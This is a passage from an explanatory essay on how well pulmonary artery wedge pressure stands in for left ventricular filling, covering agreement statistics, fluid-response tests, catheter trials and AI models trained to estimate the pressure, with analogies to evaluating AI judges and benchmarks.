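A correlation of 0.57 means that the two pressures tend to rise together, but even a very high correlation can hide large differences between them in individual patients. Bland and Altman (1986) demonstrated this in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, using two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, yet the meters could differ by almost 80 litres a minute in either direction, too much for clinical use. Their extreme case is a pair of calipers that pinches a double fold of skin, so its readings are always twice the thickness of a single layer of fat and correlate perfectly with it without ever agreeing.

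Bland and Altman proposed subtracting one measurement from the other in each person, then calculating the mean of the differences (*d*) and their standard deviation (*s*). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = *d* ± 1.96*s*

For the veterans, *d* was −2.87 mmHg and *s* about 7.3 mmHg, which gives limits of roughly −17 and +11 mmHg. The wedge pressure could be 17 mmHg too low or 11 too high, and a few patients would fall outside that range. The limits are estimated from a sample, and by Bland and Altman's formula each could be off by about 2.5 mmHg. Even if the true limits are narrower by that amount, the wedge pressure could be almost 15 mmHg too low or 9 too high.

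If the patient in shock resembled these veterans, a wedge pressure of 15 mmHg would be compatible with an LVEDP anywhere from about 4 to 32 mmHg. Adding the average error of 2.87 mmHg would raise the estimate to about 18 mmHg but leave the range just as wide. Over the whole group, this correction would reduce the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) only from 7.8 to 7.3 mmHg. It would also make the estimate worse for patients whose wedge pressure already exceeded their LVEDP, about a third of the group if the differences follow a bell curve.

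Adding the average error is useful for estimating the average LVEDP of many similar patients. Similarly, if the lenient AI judge described earlier marks every model half a point too high, subtracting half a point makes its averages comparable with another judge's, but does not show which conversations it got wrong.

### What the subgroups show

Bitar and colleagues repeated the comparison in patients with and without pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries). They concluded that both correlation and agreement were worse in patients without it, but their figures support only part of this.

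| Patients | Correlation | Average difference (wedge − LVEDP) | Limits of agreement | Width of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (101) | 0.57 | −2.9 mmHg | −17.2 to 11.5 mmHg | 28.7 mmHg |
| With pulmonary hypertension (59) | 0.54 | −1.7 mmHg | −15.9 to 12.5 mmHg | 28.5 mmHg |
| Without it (42) | Not significant | −4.4 mmHg | −18.5 to 9.6 mmHg | 28.1 mmHg |

The average error was larger in patients without pulmonary hypertension, but the scatter around it was the same. The correlation probably disappeared in these patients because their pressures covered a narrower range, with 37 of the 42 having a wedge pressure of 15 mmHg or less. Bland and Altman found a similar effect with their breathing meters. The correlation was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90 among those with high ones. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less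 well in each half than in the whole.

This matters for any surrogate that people check by correlation alone. A benchmark tested on AI models of very different ability will correlate well with almost any other measure of ability, but it may correlate poorly among the few leading models a company is choosing between, even if its errors are no larger for those models.

Bitar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17, which was not significant, in the 21 patients with COPD, and a weak correlation in patients with obesity. Both conditions affect pressure in the chest, which could plausibly explain these results. But with only 21 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the COPD correlation runs from about −0.3 to almost 0.6, so the true value could be close to the one for the whole group.

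To look for traits that distinguished patients with unusually large errors, Bitar and colleagues compared the 33 patients whose difference lay more than one standard deviation from the average with the rest. They found no significant difference in age, sex, body mass index, other diseases or medication. The 33 may not be a distinct kind of patient, since about 32 of 101 people would fall that far from the average by chance if the differences followed a bell curve. Severe narrowing of the aortic valve did not explain the scatter either, since the limits of agreement hardly changed when the researchers left out the patients who had it.

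This finding limits the use of a list of validity conditions. COPD is a sound reason to distrust a wedge pressure, but readings were not reliably safe in patients with none of the recorded diseases. The comparison may have left out the relevant trait. *Improved Interpretation of Pulmonary Artery Wedge Pressures through Left Atrial Volumetry* (Güder, Reiter and colleagues, 2024), a German study, examined 59 patients with high LVEDP, some of whom had a normal wedge pressure. Magnetic resonance imaging showed that the left atrium emptied much better in the patients with normal wedge pressure, expelling a median of 35% of its blood, against 16% in patients whose wedge pressure was also high. A vigorous atrium may keep the ventricle's high pressure from backing up into the lungs. AI evaluators who sort a judge's worst errors by customer type or conversation length could likewise miss the cause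 if nobody logged it.

### Seven patients out of fifteen

The veterans' study also shows how these errors affect diagnosis. Doctors use the 15 mmHg cut-off to separate lung disease from heart disease as the cause of pulmonary hypertension. They classify patients with a wedge pressure at or below the cut-off as having "pre-capillary" pulmonary hypertension, which starts before blood reaches the lung's capillaries. Drugs that widen the lung's arteries help some of these patients, but can worsen heart failure and raise the risk of death when the left heart is the cause.

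Bitar and colleagues used wedge pressure to classify 15 of the 59 patients with pulmonary hypertension as pre-capillary. When they applied the same cut-off to left ventricular end-diastolic pressure (LVEDP), they reclassified 7 of the 15 as post-capillary.

| | LVEDP 15 mmHg or less | LVEDP above 15 mmHg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge pressure 15 mmHg or less | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Wedge pressure above 15 mmHg | 5 | 39 | 44 |
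| Total | 13 | 46 | 59 |

The paper's main finding, that wedge pressure misclassifies almost half of these patients, is based on 7 out of 15, so the true share could plausibly be anything from about 25 to 70%. That share also depends on how common left heart disease is. Wedge pressure missed only 7 of the 46 patients with high LVEDP (15%), but nearly everyone in the group had high LVEDP, so even a modest miss rate produced many errors among the few who seemed normal. In a clinic where half of the patients had high LVEDP, the same error rates would make about 20% of the apparently pre-capillary diagnoses wrong. Similarly, an AI evaluator who knows how often a judge passes bad replies also needs to know how common bad replies are to estimate how many of the passes are wrong.

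Halpern and Taichman (2009) had made the same comparison in a larger and less ill group. Bitar and colleagues report that 37.5% of those patients had pulmonary hypertension, compared with 58.4% of the veterans, but that the average error was the same, at −2.9 mmHg, and almost half of the apparently pre-capillary patients would again have been reclassified. They take this as a sign that the relationship between the two pressures is stable across populations. The German patients are evidence against that, because their average error was 5.0 mmHg in the same direction. A correction derived from either American group would have removed little more than half of that error.

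The design of the veterans' study makes the size of the errors uncertain. It covers one hospital, and two cardiologists did 95% of the procedures without a standard protocol for taking the readings. In most cases, the cardiologist decided to measure both pressures only after seeing the patient or the early findings, so the study may have over-represented puzzling patients, whose pressures were more likely to disagree. Bland and Altman stress that poor repeatability in either method limits how well the two can agree. Because each patient contributed only one pair of readings, it is unknown how much of the scatter came from unstable measurement.

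The study's most serious weakness is its use of machine-averaged readings. Bitar and colleagues cite limits of agreement of about −5 to +7 mmHg for wedge pressures read at the end of exhalation, less than half as wide as the limits they found themselves. The patients may also have differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the error came from how the hospital read the trace, which a clinician can correct, and that the veterans' figures overstate the error of a carefully read wedge pressure. The researchers could not reread the traces to check because the hospital had not stored them. Similarly, a company that keeps an AI judge's scores but deletes the conversations could not go back and check the scores.

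### Whether the surrogate works in healthy people

A study by Güder and colleagues appears to give some support to the idea that wedge pressure is reliable in healthy people but fails in disease. All the patients had weak hearts, in which the left ventricle ejected less than half of its blood at each beat, and 75 had measurements of both wedge pressure and LVEDP. The average gap between the two pressures was close to zero in the 16 patients with normal LVEDP and 6 mmHg in the 59 with high LVEDP. The researchers concluded that agreement was high when LVEDP was normal and worsened as it rose.

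Sorting patients by LVEDP can produce this pattern even if wedge pressure is equally accurate at every level. An LVEDP reading that is too high by chance makes the patient more likely to land in the high group and also widens the gap between LVEDP and wedge pressure. A reading that is too low by chance does the opposite. For this reason, Bland and Altman warn against comparing the differences with either measurement alone and recommend comparing them with the average of both.

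The equations that Güder and colleagues fitted to their data show how much the sorting matters:

wedge pressure = 2.14 + 0.68 × LVEDP

LVEDP = 9.69 + 0.74 × wedge pressure

The first equation gives an average gap of about 1 mmHg for patients with an LVEDP of 10 mmHg and more than 7 for those with an LVEDP of 30. The second gives an average gap of about 7 mmHg for patients with a wedge pressure of 10 mmHg and about 3 for those with a wedge pressure of 25. Wedge pressure therefore seems closest to LVEDP at low pressures when patients are grouped by LVEDP, and at high pressures when they are grouped by wedge pressure. A clinician at the bedside has only the wedge pressure, so the second equation is the relevant one. In this group, 18 of the 33 patients with a normal wedge pressure had a high LVEDP, so a normal reading was poor reassurance. A high reading was more informative, since 41 of the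 42 patients with one had a high LVEDP.

The gaps varied much less among the 16 patients with normal LVEDP than among the others (standard deviations of 3.4 and 7.0 mmHg), and the sorting does not readily explain this difference. Low pressures may have less room to differ. However, these patients had heart failure, and the premise needs to be tested in healthy people.

In *Preload-independent mechanisms contribute to increased stroke volume following large volume saline infusion* (2004), Kumar, Anel and colleagues gave 36 healthy volunteers three litres of saline through a vein over three hours. In 12 of them, the researchers measured wedge pressure with a pulmonary artery catheter and used a radioactive tracer to measure the fraction of its blood each ventricle ejected, from which they calculated the ventricle's volume. Wedge pressure rose by an average of 78%, while the volume of the filled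 left ventricle (LVEDV) rose by about 8%. LVEDV rose in only 8 of the 12 and wedge pressure in at least 10, so in at least two people wedge pressure rose while the calculated volume did not. The researchers studied the other 24 volunteers by ultrasound, without a catheter. LVEDV rose in 13 of them and fell in 11, and the average barely changed.

Comparing 78% with 8% exaggerates the failure. Pressure rises exponentially with volume, so a large percentage rise in pressure should accompany a smaller percentage rise in volume. On the illustrative curve used earlier, with a *β* of 0.02 per mL, a 78% rise in pressure corresponds to an increase in volume of about 29 mL at any starting pressure. For a ventricle of 140 mL, about the average in the ultrasound group, an 8% rise is 11 mL. A clinician who relied on that curve would have overestimated the extra filling more than twofold. The volumes also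 contained errors because they were calculated from two other measurements, so some of the apparent falls in individual volunteers may be noise.

Rice, Ware and colleagues (2011), in *Vascular pedicle width in acute lung injury*, cite a paper in which Kumar's team found that wedge pressure correlates poorly with LVEDV in healthy volunteers. They suggest that compliance varies between people, and even from one heartbeat to the next. Van Ochten, Suckow and colleagues (2025), in *The structural and functional aspects of exercise-induced cardiac remodeling*, describe a study that directly supports the variation between people. It grouped 102 people aged 67 to 70 by how often they had exercised throughout adult life. Those who had exercised at least four times a week had the most compliant left ventricles, and those who had seldom exercised had stiffer ones, so the same pressure corresponded to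 a smaller volume. *Effect of aging and physical activity on left ventricular compliance* reports that older endurance athletes had a pressure-volume curve indistinguishable from that of young, inactive people.

The curve can also move within one healthy person. Van Ochten and colleagues describe a trial in which 53 inactive middle-aged people did either exercise training or yoga for two years. Exercise training made the ventricle more compliant, but yoga did not. For someone in the training group, a conversion from pressure to volume that was right at the start would have been wrong by the end, without any disease that might lead a clinician to suspect the change.

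So the premise fails for volume, at least in the form most useful to AI evaluators. Health removes some causes of error, such as a leaking valve or a scarred wall, but pressure and volume still have no fixed relation. AI evaluators may find no "healthy" conditions under which a proxy score can stand in for its target, since cardiologists never had such conditions for wedge pressure and volume.

### When the reference is also a surrogate

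Most of the evidence above compares wedge pressure with LVEDP, which is also a surrogate for volume. Good agreement between the two would not show that either measures preload, because a stiff ventricle or pressure from outside the heart can raise both without increasing volume.

Güder and colleagues compared wedge pressure with left ventricular volume measured by magnetic resonance. Among their patients with high LVEDP, median wedge pressure was 10 mmHg in those with a normal wedge pressure and 25 mmHg in those with a high one. Median LVEDV was 258 mL and 276 mL respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 121 patients, higher wedge pressures were associated with larger ventricles, though the groups overlapped widely. Imaging and catheterisation were typically three days apart, long enough for treatment to change how much the heart filled. Many of the ventricles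 had also enlarged through disease, so their volumes are a poor guide to how far the fibres were stretched.

Statisticians have studied the problem of testing one imperfect measure against another. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look better or worse than it is. For example, suppose 50 of 100 patients have underfilled ventricles, and that a reference and a new test each classify 90% of the underfilled and 90% of the others correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the new test will detect only 82% of the patients whom the reference classifies as underfilled, and so look worse than it is. If both tests misclassify the same patients, the new test will detect 100% and look better than it is.

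*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the methods for evaluating tests without an error-free reference into four main groups. Some methods correct the result algebraically, but they require that the reference's error rates are known and that its errors are unrelated to the test's errors among patients with the same true state. Wedge pressure and LVEDP do not meet the second requirement as measures of preload, because they share several causes of error. An LLM judge and a human analyst who read the same support conversation have a similar problem, because neither sees what happens to the customer afterwards.

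The choice of reference measurement also depends on what the doctor wants to know. LVEDP reflects the ventricle alone, while wedge pressure also reflects the atrium and the veins of the lung. Güder and colleagues cite studies in which a raised wedge pressure was more closely associated with symptoms and poor survival in heart failure than a raised LVEDP was. For a doctor who wants to know whether the lungs are congested, some of the difference between the two pressures is therefore information about the atrium rather than an error in the wedge pressure.

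Researchers also use wedge pressure as the reference for testing newer measurements, including estimates that AI models make from other data. Rice and colleagues tested whether the width of the great vessels on a chest X-ray could indicate how much fluid a patient with injured lungs was carrying. In 118 pairs of measurements from 71 patients, vessel width had a correlation of only 0.41 with wedge pressure. The researchers had not corrected wedge pressure for the ventilator's effect, and it tended to be higher in patients on higher ventilator settings. They suggest that the X-ray may be the better guide to fluid, since breathing and ventilation affect it less. Their data cannot settle this, because a weak correlation between two surrogates does not show which one tracks fluid less accurately.

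## Fluid-response tests and trials of catheter-guided care

A clinician who gives fluid to a patient in shock wants the heart to eject more blood. Preload matters because the Frank-Starling relation links it to the force of contraction, but the clinician can also send the heart a little more blood and measure what happens. Many intensive care clinicians now do this, rather than estimate preload, to predict whether more fluid will raise stroke volume.

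Fluid-response tests avoid several of the inferences needed to interpret wedge pressure. If extra blood clearly raises stroke volume, the heart is probably still on the steep part of its Frank-Starling curve, regardless of its compliance or the pressure around it.

A patient who responds to fluid does not necessarily need it. Singh and colleagues distinguish fluid responsiveness from euvolemia, a normal volume of body fluid that fills the heart well enough to meet the body's demand for oxygen. A person can be both euvolemic and fluid-responsive. When Kumar's team gave healthy volunteers three litres of saline, the volunteers' hearts ejected more blood with each beat, though presumably none of them had been short of fluid. The team attributed part of the rise to mechanisms other than preload, so a response to fluid does not measure preload either. The clinician still has to judge whether the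 patient needs a higher cardiac output and whether the lungs can tolerate the fluid.

### Passive leg raising

The simplest test is to infuse a bolus, but if stroke volume doesn't rise, the patient is left with fluid that did no good. Passive leg raising uses the patient's own blood instead:

1. The patient starts half sitting, with the trunk raised to 45 degrees, and the clinician measures stroke volume or cardiac output.
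2. The clinician tilts the whole bed until the trunk is flat and the legs point up at 45 degrees. Blood drains from the legs and the abdominal organs towards the chest.
3. With the legs still up, the clinician measures again and looks for a rise of more than 10%.
4. The clinician tilts the bed back, and the blood returns to where it came from.

Russell and colleagues compare the effect of a passive leg raise to a bolus of 200 to 300 mL. Tilting the bed shifts more blood than lifting the legs of someone already lying flat, because lifting the legs alone doesn't shift blood from the abdominal organs. The clinician also needs to measure cardiac output, because blood pressure is a poor substitute. Singh and colleagues describe a study of 83 intensive care patients in which blood pressure rose in only 42% of those whose output rose after fluid. Static pressures were somewhat informative in the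 same study, since only 4.5% of patients with a central venous pressure above 10 mmHg responded to fluid.

Russell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bentzer and colleagues, covering 2,260 patients, in which the leg-raising test was positive in 88% of patients whose output then rose with fluid (its sensitivity) and negative in 92% of those whose output did not (its specificity). If 50 of 100 patients would respond to fluid, the test would correctly pick out 44 and wrongly pick out 4. If only 28 would respond, it would correctly pick out about 25 and wrongly pick out about 6, so roughly one positive result in five would be wrong.

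The result also depends on the monitor. Chopra and colleagues found that one non-invasive device measured the change in stroke volume after leg raising with errors that had a standard deviation of 9%, almost as large as the 10% cut-off. If these errors follow a bell curve, about 13% of patients whose stroke volume did not change would appear to respond, and about 29% of those with a true rise of 15% would appear not to.

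A software company runs a similar test when it releases a new version of a support agent to a small share of its customers and withdraws it if their problems persist. The company observes its target directly, as the clinician observes stroke volume, and limits the harm from a bad release. But unlike the clinician, who can reverse the shift of blood, the company can't undo the bad service that some customers have already had.

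### Pulse-pressure variation

In a patient on a ventilator, every breath tests the heart without anyone moving the bed. When the machine pushes air in, pressure in the chest rises, less blood returns to the right ventricle, and the right ventricle ejects less. Blood takes about two seconds to cross the lungs, so filling of the left ventricle drops a few beats later. A heart on the steep part of its curve then ejects noticeably less, while one on the flat part barely changes. Clinicians estimate the swing from the pulse pressure (*PP*), the gap between the highest and lowest arterial pressure in one beat:

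pulse-pressure variation = 100% × (*PP*max − *PP*min) / ((*PP*max + *PP*min) / 2)

If a patient's pulse pressure varies between 46 and 38 mmHg, the variation is 8 / 42, or 19%. Published cut-offs lie between about 10 and 13%, so this patient should respond to fluid.

According to Russell and colleagues, researchers have validated that prediction only in patients who have a regular heart rhythm, make no effort to breathe for themselves, and receive large breaths of more than 8 mL per kilogram of body weight. An irregular rhythm changes the filling time, and therefore the stroke volume, from beat to beat, whatever the preload. A patient's own breaths vary in depth and lower chest pressure instead of raising it. Small breaths may change filling too little to detect.

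A patient can meet all these conditions and still get a misleading result. Wyler von Ballmoos, Takala and colleagues (2010), in *Pulse-pressure variation and hemodynamic response in patients with elevated pulmonary artery pressure*, enrolled 30 patients who had just had heart surgery or were in septic shock from severe infection. They excluded six for an irregular heart rhythm and two for breathing on their own. The other 22 met the usual conditions but had raised pressure in the pulmonary artery. Their doctors ordered 69 fluid boluses of 200 mL, and stroke volume rose by more than 10% after only 19 of them (28%).

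Pulse-pressure variation was at least 13% before 46 of the boluses, and 13 of those worked, also 28%, as did about a quarter of the rest. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a successful bolus followed a higher reading than an unsuccessful one, was 0.555, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Wedge pressure would have helped little, since before the boluses in surgical patients it averaged 12 mmHg when stroke volume then rose and 13 mmHg when it did not.

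The right ventricle is probably the cause. A ventilator breath also makes it harder to push blood through the lungs. A weak right ventricle already pumping against high pressure then ejects much less during each breath, so the pulse pressure swings even when the patient has plenty of fluid. In support of this, the fraction of its blood that the right ventricle ejected fell after 44% of the unsuccessful boluses and none of the successful ones. The study is small, many patients contributed several boluses, and researchers dispute how well a catheter measures that fraction. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the pulse pressure swing was a useful measure in these patients.

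Wyler von Ballmoos and colleagues point out that doctors now use the pulmonary artery catheter less, so they can easily overlook raised pulmonary artery pressure. A hospital that replaces the catheter with pulse-pressure variation therefore loses one way to detect when pulse-pressure variation fails, and needs to use ultrasound instead. An AI company that retires a discredited benchmark should likewise keep any data it needs to check the replacement.

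### Randomised trials of the catheter

A catheter reading can be accurate without helping patients. The balloon-tipped catheter came into use in 1970 and, according to Cochrane's 2013 systematic review *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care*, spread without a rigorous evaluation of its benefit. *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* recounts that Gore and colleagues reported in 1987 higher mortality among heart attack patients who had a catheter, which led to an editorial calling for a "moratorium". Their study did not adjust for how ill the patients were, but the much larger SUPPORT study of 1996 did, and it also found more deaths within 30 days.

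Randomised trials followed in the 2000s. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reports the British PAC-Man trial, in which 65 intensive care units enrolled 1,041 patients whose doctors thought they needed a catheter. Half were randomly assigned to have one. In the catheter group, 68% died in hospital, compared with 66% of the control group. The catheter's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 fewer and 8 more deaths per 100 patients. Inserting the catheter caused complications in 46 of 486 patients, none of them fatal.

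Many of the control patients were still monitored. Harvey, Stevens and colleagues report in *An evaluation of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* that 43 of the 65 units used other devices to measure cardiac output in the control group. In those units, the trial compared the catheter with these devices as well as with ordinary care.

Other trials had similar results. A Canadian trial in high-risk surgical patients found no benefit from the catheter and more blood clots in the lungs. The ESCAPE trial of patients with worsening heart failure found that those with a catheter neither lived longer over six months nor spent less time in hospital. A Cochrane review combined 13 trials with 5,686 patients. In general intensive care, the risk of death with a catheter was 1.02 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09), which makes a large benefit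 from routine use very unlikely. For high-risk surgery, the estimate was 0.98 (0.74 to 1.29), and this interval is wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm.

These results contributed to the steep fall in catheter use described earlier. Heart surgery was an exception. *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* reports that American heart surgeons and anaesthetists used the catheter more often between 2010 and 2014.

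### What a null result can show

A catheter can save a life only if the reading is accurate enough, the doctor interprets it correctly, the reading changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better. A trial of catheter-guided care tests all these conditions together. When the trial finds no benefit, wedge pressure may have been misleading, but a later step may also have failed.

There is evidence that physicians make mistakes in choosing treatment that even a perfectly accurate wedge pressure would not prevent. *Pulmonary artery catheter use and in-hospital outcomes in cardiac surgery* (Rong, Luhmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that gave 417 critical care physicians a real case with catheter readings. Only about a third chose the treatment that experts recommended, and another third suggested one that could have harmed the patient.

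Some treatment rules were also wrong. In the early 1970s, Shoemaker and colleagues noticed that trauma patients who survived had higher cardiac output and oxygen delivery than those who died. Doctors began using the catheter to help raise other patients to the same unusually high levels. Singh and colleagues describe early successes, including a trial in surgical patients in which 4% died with this approach and 30% without it. But later trials in intensive care found no benefit, and one found lower survival with this approach. High output may have been a sign of a strong heart, in which case forcing a weak heart to match it would not give the patient the same chance of survival. Singh and colleagues suggest that such trials discredited the catheter when the flaw may have been the target levels.

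Shah and colleagues offered a related explanation in a 2005 meta-analysis, discussed in *Sepsis Management in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*. They suggested that doctors had no effective treatments to pair with the readings. If all the available treatments work equally well or equally badly, using a measurement to choose among them makes no difference.

Even a useful measurement can have an effect too small for a trial to detect. If wedge pressure were perfectly accurate, knowing it changed the treatment of one patient in five, and the new treatment lowered those patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points, mortality across all patients would fall by 1 percentage point. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group, compared with about 500 in PAC-Man, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 67% to 66%.

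Improving a monitored measurement can likewise leave the outcome unchanged. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial in 150 patients having lung surgery. In one group, doctors followed a fixed set of rules when an AI-based index predicted a fall in blood pressure. These patients spent less time with low blood pressure than those under standard care, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. The trial had too few cases to detect a modest benefit, but its results give no sign that steadier blood pressure protected the kidneys.

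Positive trials have the same ambiguity. Yao and colleagues also report a trial in 1,180 surgical patients at high risk of kidney injury. Half received a package of care that included close monitoring of the circulation, sometimes by catheter, and avoidance of drugs that harm the kidneys. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of this group, compared with 22.3% of the other patients. The trial doesn't show how much of this difference, if any, was due to the monitoring.

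Researchers could isolate the value of wedge pressure by treating two groups of patients under the same rule, with doctors using wedge pressure in one group and an ultrasound measurement in the other. They could test the rule itself by giving every patient a catheter and varying what doctors do with the readings. Cochrane calls for trials of catheter-guided protocols in specific groups of patients. An AI company that gave its developers a new judge's scores and saw no improvement for customers would need the same kind of experiment, because the scores might be wrong or the developers might have no helpful changes to choose from.

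### Cardiac surgery and cardiogenic shock

Defenders of the catheter argue that the trials studied the wrong patients. *Evolving Evidence-Driven Strategies in Cardiogenic Shock Management* reports that only 1.8% of the patients in ESCAPE were in cardiogenic shock, and that the other large trials enrolled mixed groups of critically ill or surgical patients. Singh and colleagues add that many trials let doctors exclude patients they thought would benefit from the catheter. Defenders also say that specialised shock teams now read the traces more skilfully than general units did twenty years ago, and can act on a worrying reading by inserting a mechanical pump to support the heart.

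This case is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing patients whose doctors chose a catheter with patients whose doctors did not. The results vary with the kind of patient. For heart surgery, Rong and colleagues combined seven studies, and *Association of pulmonary artery catheter with in-hospital outcomes after cardiac surgery* analysed American hospital records from 1999 to 2019. For heart failure and shock, Baldetti and colleagues describe Hernandez and colleagues' analysis of American records. *Invasive hemodynamic monitoring-guided resuscitation improves survival in shock* (Nagy, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of several monitoring devices. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means more deaths with a catheter.

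| Study | Patients | Deaths in hospital, with catheter compared with without |
|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Heart surgery | Odds ratio 1.57 (1.12 to 2.20) |
| *Association of pulmonary artery catheter with in-hospital outcomes after cardiac surgery* | Heart surgery | Odds ratio 1.04 (0.96 to 1.12) |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Heart failure without shock | 9.9% and 3.3% |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Cardiogenic shock | 35.1% and 39.2% |
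| Nagy and colleagues | Cardiogenic shock | Odds ratio 0.68 (0.60 to 0.78) |

The catheter might harm some patients and help others, but doctors' choices about who gets one could produce the same pattern. In heart surgery and ordinary heart failure, doctors tend to reserve the catheter for the sickest patients, which makes it look harmful. In cardiogenic shock, nearly everyone is very sick, so doctors may choose the patients they still expect to save. Hospitals with expert shock teams may also use the catheter more, and patients who die in the first few hours may never get one. Each of these would make the catheter look beneficial. Researchers adjust for the differences they can find in the records, but the records seldom include a doctor's hunch about a patient's chances.

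Randomisation would solve this problem, as long as doctors keep to the assigned groups. In the only randomised trial that Rong and colleagues found, the anaesthetists judged 46 of the 74 control patients high-risk and moved them to the catheter group before surgery. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* reports better adherence in the PUMA pilot at three Australian hospitals, where 147 of 149 low-risk patients received the catheter they were assigned, either a pulmonary artery catheter or a shorter one that stops near the heart.

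The PUMA team tested whether a full trial was feasible, and it was. Kidney injury occurred in 34% of the patients with a pulmonary artery catheter and 19% of those without one. This is a reason to measure kidney injury in the full trial, but it is weak evidence of harm. The team compared many outcomes, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one patient's result had changed. The team set no rules for treatment so that the trial would reflect ordinary practice. A full trial with this design could show whether hospitals should keep using the catheter in low-risk surgery, but not whether its readings are accurate.

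The title of Nagy and colleagues' meta-analysis states that monitoring improves survival in shock, a stronger claim than the data can support. Over 99% of its 636,441 patients had cardiogenic shock, but none of its seven randomised trials studied that condition specifically. Five studied septic shock with a different device, which does not measure wedge pressure. Across all types of shock and all devices, the odds of dying in hospital were a third lower with monitoring. The odds of dying within 30 days, which came from a different and much smaller set of data, did not clearly differ (odds ratio 0.89, 0.74 to 1.07). Monitored patients were also far more likely to receive a mechanical pump. The readings may have prompted doctors to use one, or doctors may have already decided to treat those patients more aggressively.

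The Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock (PACCS) trial is meant to establish whether using a catheter affects hospital deaths among patients with cardiogenic shock. According to *Contemporary approach to cardiogenic shock care*, 400 patients receive either a catheter within six hours or care with no catheter for at least the first 48 hours. The trial began in August 2022. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial*, gives September 2025 as the planned date for completing the main data, but TrialX's copy, under the same title, still listed the trial as recruiting in August 2026.

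PACCS may be too small to show clearly whether the catheter helps. If 30% of the control group die, a conventional trial of 400 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the catheter cut deaths to about 18%. In an observational study of similar patients, 17.3% of those who got a catheter early died, compared with 27.7% of those who got one late or not at all, and the true effect is probably smaller than that difference. The trial also enrols only patients whose shock comes from worsening heart failure, so it would not include the patient who went into shock two days after a heart attack.

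## AI models trained to estimate wedge pressure

The need for a catheter rules out wedge pressure for routine monitoring at home. Several teams have therefore trained AI models to estimate it from signals recorded outside the body. Developers pair each patient's recording with a label, the value that the model should predict, and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels. They then score it on patients whose data they held back. The score measures agreement with the label, so a clinician who wants to know about preload has to make one more inference than before:

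model output → wedge pressure → LVEDP → LVEDV

Some developers use an ultrasound measurement as the label instead, so nothing in the training ties the output to a catheter reading.

### A sensor on the chest

*SEISMIC-HF 1* (Cheema and Tibrewala, 2025) reviews a study of a wearable patch that records the heart's electrical activity, its vibrations, and changes in blood volume in small vessels. At 15 American sites, 943 patients with known or suspected heart failure wore the patch during a catheterisation their doctors had already scheduled. The investigators analysed only the 310 whose left ventricles ejected 40% or less of their blood at each beat, then dropped 77 whose data failed quality control. They trained a model on four fifths of the remaining 233 and tested it on the rest, about 47 people.

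In the test group, predictions and catheter readings had a correlation of 0.74, with limits of agreement of −9.9 to 11.9 mmHg. A prediction of 15 mmHg could therefore go with a catheter reading of 5 or 25. Because there were so few test patients, each limit could be off by almost 3 mmHg. The model is still informative. Its typical error was less than 6 mmHg, compared with about 9 for guessing the average for everyone, since wedge pressure had a standard deviation of 9.4 mmHg among these patients. Cheema and Tibrewala consider the model's accuracy similar to that of sensors implanted in the pulmonary artery, though Tibrewala was a co-author of the original presentation.

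These figures leave open how well the patch estimates pressure in the ventricle. If predictions have a correlation of *r*₁ with wedge pressure, and wedge pressure has a correlation of *r*₂ with LVEDP, the correlation between predictions and LVEDP can lie anywhere in this range:

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If *r*₁ is 0.74 and *r*₂ is 0.57, the value from the veterans, the correlation between the model's estimates and LVEDP could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.97. This is only an illustration, because the two groups of patients differed, but it shows that a model with a good score could be an excellent guide to LVEDP or a useless one.

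How closely the model estimates LVEDP depends largely on whether it can learn the errors in its labels. Random mistakes in reading the trace can't be predicted from the patch's signals, so they average out with enough training data, and the model could then be closer to LVEDP than the readings it learned from. A leaking mitral valve consistently raises the averaged wedge pressure and probably also changes the heart's vibrations, so the model could learn to reproduce that error. If a patient with a leak has an LVEDP of 12 mmHg and a wedge pressure of 20, a model that predicts 20 gets a perfect score, while one that predicts 12 appears to be 8 mmHg wrong. A model trained to imitate an LLM judge could similarly learn the judge's preference for long answers.

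### Ultrasound measurements as labels

Hospitals have far more ultrasound scans than catheter readings, so many developers take their training labels from ultrasound. A common label is the ratio E/e′. E is the peak speed of blood entering the left ventricle early in filling, and e′ is the speed of the ring around the mitral valve at that moment. High atrial pressure makes the blood enter faster, and a ventricle that relaxes poorly moves the ring more slowly, so a high ratio suggests a high filling pressure.

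*Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (Murray, Temperley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of AI models that use ultrasound. Two of them show how much the label and the test matter. Salem Omar and colleagues trained a model in 2018 to recognise a high E/e′, while Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs in 2026 on wedge pressure itself. The table includes each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

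| | Salem Omar and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 130 | 621, from two hospitals |
| Label | E/e′ of 13 or more | Wedge pressure of 18 mmHg or more |
| Test patients | 44, held back from training | 335, from a third hospital |
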